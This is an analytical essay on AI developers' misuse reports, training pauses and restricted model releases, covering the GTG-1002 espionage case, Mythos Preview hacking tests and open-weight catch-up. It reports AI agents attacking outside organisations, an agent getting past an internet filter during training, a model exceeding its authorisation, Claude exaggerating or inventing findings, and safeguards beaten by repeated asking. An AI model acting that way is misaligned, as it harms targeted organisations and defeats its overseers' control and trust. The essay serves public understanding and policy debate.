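The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence that developers will restrain themselves, but incidents explain most of these pauses better than written commitments do. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The decision to rewrite the rules suggests that the existing ones were not enough to make OpenAI stop.

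OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting the training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the decision to an agent that got past an internet filter during training. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Outside pressure may also have contributed, since Amodei had called for a slowdown less than two weeks earlier and Altman had agreed.

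The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a safety framework working as intended. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but held it back after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Still, a failed test does not show that a written rule required the decision. After two months of embarrassing incidents, OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid another one, whatever its framework required.

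Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had recently disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, so an incident is again the most likely cause of the pause.

Anthropic's later delay of pre-training is harder to explain this way. The written policy probably did not require it, because Anthropic was not clearly ahead and had no strong evidence that all its competitors had adequate safeguards. Since April 2026 the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause in other circumstances, but does not require it to. Anthropic announced the delay on the same day that Amodei asked for new laws, when a visible sacrifice would have made his proposals more persuasive.

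Written commitments more clearly affect decisions that require less sacrifice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6, citing that promise, even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the relevant threshold.

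## Does misuse research inform the public or promote the company?

Misuse research can influence policy before anyone has drafted a law. A researcher names a threat, supplies evidence that it is real and suggests who should deal with it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations, and urged security teams to try using AI for defence. It filed its summary of the case under "Policy". Within days, US senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation, according to The Decoder.

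Murphy and Anthropic drew different lessons from the same events. A case of AI-assisted hacking could justify rules for developers, limits on open models or more spending on AI-based defences. A developer that describes such a case also sells the product involved and usually holds most of the evidence.

### The 2018 forecast

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Three of its authors worked at OpenAI and two at Endgame, a cybersecurity company. Most of the others worked at universities and think tanks, including Oxford, Cambridge, Yale, Stanford and the Center for a New American Security, and one was at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. OpenAI therefore helped write the report but could not treat it as a company document.

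Brundage and colleagues divided the threats into three domains. Digital security covered hacking and online deception, physical security covered drones and other robots, and political security covered surveillance, propaganda and faked video. Their main argument was that AI could do the labour that limits attacks. For example, a fraudster who writes a personal message to each victim succeeds more often than one who sends everybody the same email, but spends much longer writing. If AI writes the messages, more people can carry out the personalised attack and aim it at more victims.

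They made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
- AI researchers should take the harmful uses of their work seriously, and warn the relevant people when they foresee one.
- The field should borrow good practices from older ones such as computer security, including "red teaming", in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.
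- More kinds of people should join the discussion.

None of this would have burdened OpenAI much. The first recommendation even included the condition that policymakers not impede research unless the benefits were worth it, which any AI company would welcome. But Brundage and colleagues warned against using fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was competition. A report designed only to promote OpenAI would probably have omitted that warning.

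The forecasts have been more accurate about what would happen than about when. Brundage and colleagues considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, by early 2023. They knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack at the time, although 62% of people surveyed at a hacking conference expected one within a year. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote in 2026 that the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks two years earlier. Hacking by general-purpose AI therefore arrived after the five-year period ended.

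Some of the misuse predicted in the 2018 report did later appear, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes the case of a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which is close to the 2018 prediction that AI would reduce the expertise needed for attacks. Faked video began to spread while Brundage and colleagues were still writing. Their forecasts about physical attacks are harder to check against developers' records, because a developer can see what people ask its model but not what a drone does. Biological weapons, which are now central to Anthropic's safety framework, were not one of the report's three domains.

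Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities for their scenarios and said they were not definitive forecasts, so it is difficult to score the report's accuracy. A prediction that criminals will adopt a useful technology is likely to come true eventually, and a legislator would have learned more from an estimate of how soon.

### From forecasts to case reports

Developers now publish accounts of misuse they have caught. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's October 2025 update described hackers using its models to make fairly basic malware. OpenAI matched the hackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques so that security teams could compare it with what they already knew. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and a much longer one in September 2026.

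A developer can see users' actual requests, which nobody could study in 2018, but it also chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledged that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it had found, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Readers can learn from these cases what some people have managed to do with Claude, but not how often it happens.

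In 2026 Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to build attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This is more informative than a few striking cases, but it still describes only the accounts Anthropic caught. Suppose 1,000 accounts are used to write malware and another 1,000 to commit fraud. If Anthropic catches 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, two-thirds of the banned accounts will have been used for malware, even though the two kinds of misuse are equally common.

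Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm between December 2025 and August 2026. Six are harms such as hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The seventh, CyberScoop reports, is distillation, or training a new model on the answers of an existing one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. Copying could be a security problem if the copies lack Claude's safeguards. It also harms Anthropic's business, and readers who see it in the same report as biological weapons may think it is a similar kind of threat.

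Journalists can make a warning stronger when they report it. The Associated Press wrote that Anthropic had blocked research that "could have led to" biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said the same 154-page report included cases of scientists using the models to develop such weapons. A legislator who read only the Examiner article would think something much worse had happened.

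### What Anthropic claimed about GTG-1002

The November 2025 espionage report is the best test of whether these documents inform people, because so many specialists examined it. Anthropic noticed the hackers, whom it calls GTG-1002, in mid-September. It spent ten days investigating, banned their accounts, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

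Anthropic claimed that Claude had independently done 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a cyberattack. It believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

The report contains little that an outsider could check. Anthropic's main evidence that Claude acted independently was the operation's speed. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at several per second. No person could have typed them, but ordinary hacking software is fast too, so the speed does little to show how much judgement Claude contributed.

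Anthropic also gave two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People supplied between 1% and 14% of the working time, a little less than the 10 to 20% of total effort that Anthropic estimated. But time is a crude measure, because the five minutes a person spends deciding whether to go ahead may matter more than an hour of searching by Claude.

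Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a more modest account in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said people had done the hardest part, which was building the software that directed Claude. People also reviewed Claude's findings before the operation moved on. Klein estimated that the same work would have needed a team of about ten without Claude, and said Anthropic had not called the attack fully automatic, because it still needed a human operator.

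This is still worrying, since one operator who can do the work of ten can attack more organisations, but it doesn't mean that anybody could launch such an attack. Anthropic blurred this distinction when it wrote that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind, since the group in its own example had skilled people and plenty of resources.

CyberScoop also overstated Anthropic's claim. Its article began by reporting that Anthropic said the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said that they targeted about 30 and got into a few.

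### What the critics objected to

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the address of a server the attackers used, that let other organisations check whether the same people have broken into their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained nothing readers could act on and that existing defences could already detect the techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others it had agreements with.

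Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wanted to know more. She wrote that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable Claude's work had been.

Others doubted the whole story. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called it a "marketing stunt", according to Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quoted Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, as refusing to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had claimed that one of its models could find complex vulnerabilities, but an outside researcher showed that the model had apparently invented both the flaw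 and the fix.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the networking company Cisco, accepted that the attack had happened but found it odd that Chinese state hackers had used Claude, since they could have used a private model and an American developer was likely to notice them. She suggested that they had wanted the US government to see what they could do. If she is right, the case is weaker evidence of how spies normally work, because those who want to stay hidden would avoid Claude.

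Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected on political grounds. He told Murphy that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" and accused those people of using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. Meta had its own interest in how governments treated open models.

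His accusation does not fit the report very well, because Anthropic did not ask for a law in it and the hackers had used a closed model. The case does support one argument against open models, though, because Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts, and nobody can ban a person who runs an open model on their own computers.

The accusation of marketing fits better. Near the end of the report, Anthropic asked why it should keep releasing models that people could misuse in this way. It answered that the same abilities made Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and recommended that security teams experiment with AI. That may be good advice, but it also gave readers a reason to buy Claude in a report about a failure of Claude's safeguards.

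Little later evidence confirms Anthropic's account of the campaign. MITRE, a US nonprofit that maintains the standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, now lists the campaign and describes the hackers as having a "likely" link to China, but its description follows Anthropic's closely and so adds little independent confirmation. ThreatCluster, a site that collects security news, lists reports from August 2026 of a separate autonomous campaign, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker used DeepSeek's AI against more than 460 servers. By then OpenAI's own agents had also attacked outside companies. These events make Anthropic's general warning more plausible, but they don't show whether Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in September 2025.

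### Three tests for a warning

An official reading a company's misuse report needs to know whether it is true, how to respond, and whether the company would have published it if the findings had been bad for business. Each question suggests a way to test the report.

Outsiders can test a developer's claim about what a model can do by trying the model themselves. Nobody can rerun a past attack, so the nearest equivalent is for another investigator to examine the logs or the victims' systems. It is unclear whether anyone has confirmed Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 this way. Anthropic's private partners may have been able to check parts of it, but there is no public account of what they found.

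A report should also give defenders enough detail to find or stop the attack. This can conflict with safety, because some details also help attackers. Indicators of compromise usually don't help attackers, and other organisations publish them. The Stack notes that in October 2025 the security company Volexity released indicators for a different group, believed to be linked to China, which Volexity thought was using AI. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 meets this standard only for organisations inside its sharing agreements. Those outside, such as a small manufacturer, were warned about the threat without being told what to look for.

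Anthropic's September 2026 report was more useful because it included samples of malicious code and the prompts used to produce it. The samples don't make Anthropic's selection of cases any easier to check, though. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who still complained that nobody could verify the company's claims.

The last test is whether publishing hurt the developer, for example by reducing sales, damaging its reputation or inviting regulation. A company that wants only publicity will avoid disclosures that do it serious harm, so such harm is some evidence of sincerity. Anthropic admitted that hackers had got past its safeguards, and that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. The second admission is particularly awkward for a company that sells Claude as a reliable tool for work. But the message that foreign spies had chosen Claude for difficult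 work was also flattering, and the overall harm to Anthropic seems to have been modest.

A company can profit from a true warning or give up a lot to publish a false one, so what it gives up is better evidence of its motive than of the warning's accuracy. Replication should therefore count for more when the two disagree. Replicating the 2018 report means waiting to see whether events support it, and they have supported much of it, even though OpenAI gave up little by taking part.

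### An outside check on Mythos Preview

Claims about what a model can do are easier to replicate than claims about an attack. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected users. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported its own test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

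The Institute used two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the Institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

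Ten attempts is a small sample, so a model that succeeds in 3 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which the Institute tested in May, completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had finished that one before.

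The simulations were easier than many real attacks. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

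These results also fit Klein's account that the GTG-1002 hackers needed people to supervise the work. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, after the espionage campaign, and on average completed only half the steps of an undefended simulation. The hackers were using older models against real targets.

So Anthropic was broadly right that Mythos Preview was a significant advance. Critics had a better case that it was not unique. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that GPT-5.5's release did not cause a catastrophe. In May the AI Security Institute reported that both models had substantially exceeded its earlier estimates of progress. In February it had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months.

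LeCun called the "Mythos drama" the product of "self-delusion", according to TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was responding to a claim by Aisle, an AI security company, that smaller and cheaper models could repeat much of the analysis Anthropic had shown off. Aisle's claim, if true, weakens Anthropic's advertising more than its warning. Mythos Preview would be less special than Anthropic suggested, but the danger would be harder to contain because more people can get the cheaper models.

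The Institute also gave defenders advice, mostly familiar steps such as installing security updates, controlling who has access to systems and keeping good logs. That advice would be just as sound if Anthropic had exaggerated.

Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model and, according to Epoch AI, launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Some of that money presumably also brought the company goodwill and future customers.

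In June 2026 the Trump administration cracked down on Anthropic's models to try to avert an AI hacking crisis. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, complained that this set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security leaders wrote in a letter that people could get the same capability from GPT-5.5 or Chinese models, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). It isn't clear how far Anthropic's own warnings contributed to the ban. But a developer that stresses how dangerous its models are may convince a government to restrict them, which makes fear a less attractive marketing strategy than critics often assume.

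### A biology trial with 153 novices

Developers also warn that AI could help people with little training to make biological weapons. Much of the evidence comes from written tests, in which models now outperform experts on some questions about laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps novices in a real laboratory.

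The participants were 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, got internet access and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. The other 76 got only internet access. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The judges did not know who had used AI.

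The main measure, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of significance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

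Specialists and people with good forecasting records had expected AI to help much more than it did. In a survey, they predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would succeed, and both figures were too high. This is a reason to be careful with warnings about biology that rest only on written tests and expert opinion.

But the trial did not show that AI is useless to novices. So few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. AI users also got further through almost every stage of the work. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered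 novices, to 2.62.

The trial is strong on replication, because Hong and colleagues tested several developers' models and registered their main measure before they began. It is also useful to officials, since it shows where novices got stuck. It is harder to judge whether the result went against the industry's interests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. A finding of little effect undercuts developers' warnings about their models, but it also reassures governments that might otherwise restrict them, so either outcome would have been acceptable to the industry.

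Hong and colleagues caution that their result is not an estimate of the worst that the best models could do. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. More experienced users might have done better. The models have also changed. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, the same month that Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so officials could not learn from the trial how much the newest model on sale would help a novice.

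## Does holding back a model reduce harm?

A developer that takes its own warnings seriously can delay a model or limit who uses it. Other companies will usually build something similar before long, so a delay seldom removes a danger for good. Its benefit depends on how much time it gives people and what they do with that time.

### GPT-2's nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced four versions of GPT-2 but released only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). The largest had about 1.5 billion. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million one in August and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues,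 2019) explains what OpenAI and its partners learned during this staged release.

Bigger models tend to write better, so OpenAI hoped that studying each version of GPT-2 would help it decide whether to release the next, larger one. It also gave four outside groups early access, under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied whether readers believed fake news written by the model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text it had generated.

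The Cornell researchers gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article and had it write the rest. They produced 20 continuations with each of the three larger versions and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for the two largest versions, which was statistically similar to the real articles.

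A spammer who wanted thousands of articles could not pick the best ones by hand, so the researchers ran a second study with automatic filtering. The full model was only slightly better than the 774-million-parameter version, mostly in its best articles rather than its average ones. Readers often noticed mistakes but excused them because the story sounded plausible. By August, OpenAI had therefore released most of the ability to deceive that it was worried about, so the last three months of delay probably did little to protect readers.

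Detection worked fairly well in the laboratory. A simple program could tell GPT-2's writing from a person's 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. A better detector reached about 95% on the largest. That is still too low for screening posts on a social network. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts come from GPT-2, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post. It catches 95 of GPT-2's posts, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so only about 16% of the flagged posts are GPT-2's.

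People can also make detection harder by training a model further on their own material. Middlebury's researchers did this to GPT-2 with four collections of extremist writing. Its output quickly came to reflect each ideology, and an existing detector missed most of it.

OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing how to misuse the model, most of them with little technical skill, but found no clear cases of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the people it was meant to guard against. They admitted that a government or a sophisticated criminal group could have misused the model without their noticing.

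Meanwhile, others were building their own versions. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. When OpenAI released the full model, it cited the lack of visible misuse, its partners' findings, and useful applications such as correcting grammar and completing code. Solaiman and colleagues also conceded that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce the model.

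### A false alarm or a rehearsal?

The staged release "sparked debate", according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of a model that wrote passable paragraphs, and won a lot of publicity by doing so. Altman has since conceded the first point, calling the concern "a misplaced worry".

The lack of misuse before November 2019 is poor evidence for the critics, since the delay itself might have prevented some misuse. The period afterwards is a better test because anyone could then use the full model. Altman made his judgement more than six years into that period.

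The usual defence of holding back GPT-2 is that OpenAI was practising for models that would be dangerous. Some of what it did at the time supports this. It published a template of its agreement with partners because it expected such partnerships to matter more as models improved. It also worked on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations. The practice can be useful even if GPT-2 was harmless. But OpenAI had described the danger as a real possibility, and people who remember a false alarm may be slower to believe later warnings.

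In 2019, researchers studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before OpenAI released them to the public. Altman traces iterative deployment back to GPT-2, but it reverses that order, because OpenAI releases a model to the public and then studies what happens.

Iterative deployment is a sensible way to learn about harms that are small, visible and reversible, such as a chatbot giving bad advice, but a poor way to learn whether a model can help someone create a new pathogen. Altman acknowledges that OpenAI needs other safety strategies too, and that no developer could deal with the pathogen risk alone. Iterative deployment also suits OpenAI's business, because each step is a product it can sell.

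### What a developer controls after release

Most developers now keep their models on their own computers and let customers use them through an app or an interface for other software. The developer can then monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban users and withdraw the model. Customers have to send the developer their data and accept any changes it makes to the model. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues called an easy public interface for producing text in bulk a "substantial threat", because unskilled people could use it. OpenAI opened an interface to GPT-3, a much larger model, the following year, but it could cut off anyone who abused it.

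A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control permanently. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the trade-off in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it and study its inner workings, and nobody can take it away from them. But the developer can no longer fix a weak safeguard in their copies. When DeepSeek's open V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it agreed.

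Restricted access keeps a dangerous ability away from most attackers, but also from most defenders and paying customers. It works only if the developer vets users well and nobody leaks the model. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

Meta used open weights to influence the industry. It began releasing the weights of its Llama models for free in 2023. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the business reasons, saying that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and that he wanted outside developers to build tools around Llama so that Meta would never depend on a competitor's closed system. If thousands of companies build on a free model, competitors find it harder to charge for a similar one, and the companies using it have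 a reason to oppose laws that would restrict open models.

In April 2026 Meta withheld the weights of its new flagship model, Muse Spark, though it has not abandoned open models altogether. Fear of hacking doesn't seem to explain the change. Muse Spark succeeded 0% of the time in one test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to figures from Meta that Epoch AI collected. Meta may have worried about other dangers, but a simpler explanation is that giving away a model makes much less sense for a company that hopes to join the leading developers than for one trying to weaken them.

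### Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, participants shared $100 million in free credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent and $125 per million received. Anthropic also donated $4 million and promised to report on progress after 90 days.

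Anthropic later began restricting an ability instead of a whole model. Its Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. Anthropic loses much less revenue this way because it can sell the safeguarded version to everyone else, but the public's safety then depends on those safeguards.

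OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September 2026, after deciding it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities at first. OpenAI plans to give more defenders access through Daybreak, the programme it had already used to restrict the strongest cyber features of GPT-5.6.

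About a week after Anthropic announced its restricted model Mythos Preview in 2026, OpenAI gave only selected users access to a hacking model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, as Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports. OpenAI must have been working on that model already, so it may not have been copying Anthropic.

In August, Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, decided to hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls. The delay was short compared with the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in full. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, which is hard to enforce once anyone can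 download and alter the model.

### How much time did Anthropic buy?

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders. In July 2026, it estimated that the best open models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models in general were about four months behind closed ones.

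Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so these estimates imply dates by which an open model should have matched it.

| Assumption | Expected date of an equal open model |
|---|---|
| Open models trail by 4 months | 7 August 2026 |
| Open models trail by 7 months | 7 November 2026 |
| The gap returns to the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for much of 2025 | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 |
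| Closed rivals need 7 months to catch up, and open models another 4 to 7 | 7 March to 7 June 2027 |

The last row allows for Mythos Preview being unusually good. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. AISI also cautioned that its estimate might not predict how soon open models would repeat such a large jump. In July, Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open model was close to Mythos at exploits.

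Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic then tested both models on flaws in the Chrome browser. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

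So an open model caught up on exploits, the ability Anthropic was most worried about, near the early end of the range. Anthropic benefits from portraying a competitor's open model as dangerous, but outside tests also found a large advance. CAISI considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading US models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

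GLM-5.3 may still have trailed Mythos Preview on longer attacks. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5, which is only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

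Anthropic's restrictions should not get credit for the whole five months, because Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone with safeguards against hacking, as it now does with Fable 5. Fasano and colleagues report that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. If safeguards that strong had been ready in April, restricting access would have added little. But the hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 had fooled Claude, so caution was reasonable.

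### What defenders did with the time

A head start helps only if fixes reach users before attackers get the same ability. Suppose defenders find 50 flaws a week for 20 weeks, and each fix takes six weeks to write and deliver. When attackers then get an equally good model, users are protected from 700 of the 1,000 flaws, and 300 remain open. If each fix takes 12 weeks, 600 remain open. In this example, cutting the patching time from 12 weeks to six protects users from as many additional flaws as another six weeks' head start would.

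Anthropic says Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Epoch AI used public records to count serious flaws across 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May.

Mythos Preview may not account for all of this, because Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Anthropic could have paid for a search with older models without holding anything back, but letting defenders use its best model first required withholding that model.

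The experience of Mozilla, the Glasswing participant that makes the Firefox browser, illustrates how hard it is to use the time well. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the "patch gap", the period between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

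Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Z.ai's safeguards never intervened. Developing the method cost over $100,000, and a similar effort against Chrome failed. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. Otherwise, early access for defenders could also help attackers, who could study the resulting stream of published fixes.

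Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, took the most sceptical view of Anthropic's caution. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible damage. Then "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, strained the people who respond to attacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

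Neither the calm in September nor the wave in October shows whether restricting Mythos Preview reduced harm. A disclosure often means that a defender found a flaw first, so a rise in disclosures can be good news. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent nearly five months fixing software. If Mythos had been released openly in April, all those flaws would still have been unfixed. If the damage after August was small, that head start may be one reason. The restriction probably reduced harm somewhat, but nobody has shown by how much.

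### Who gains from restriction

Anthropic clearly gained, as both investors and officials took its technology seriously. Within about a week of the announcement, investors were offering to back the company at a valuation of $800 billion, more than double the figure two months earlier, and Semafor linked the offers to Mythos. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about cyber risk. The $100 million in free credits also cost Anthropic less than the same amount in cash, since it only had to pay for the computing.

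Defenders gained too, including many without access to the model. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the fix protects all 200 million users once they update. That is a good reason to start with the makers of widely used software, even though many are rich companies. A hospital or small manufacturer that writes some of its own software gains much less, because no Glasswing participant will look for the flaws in it.

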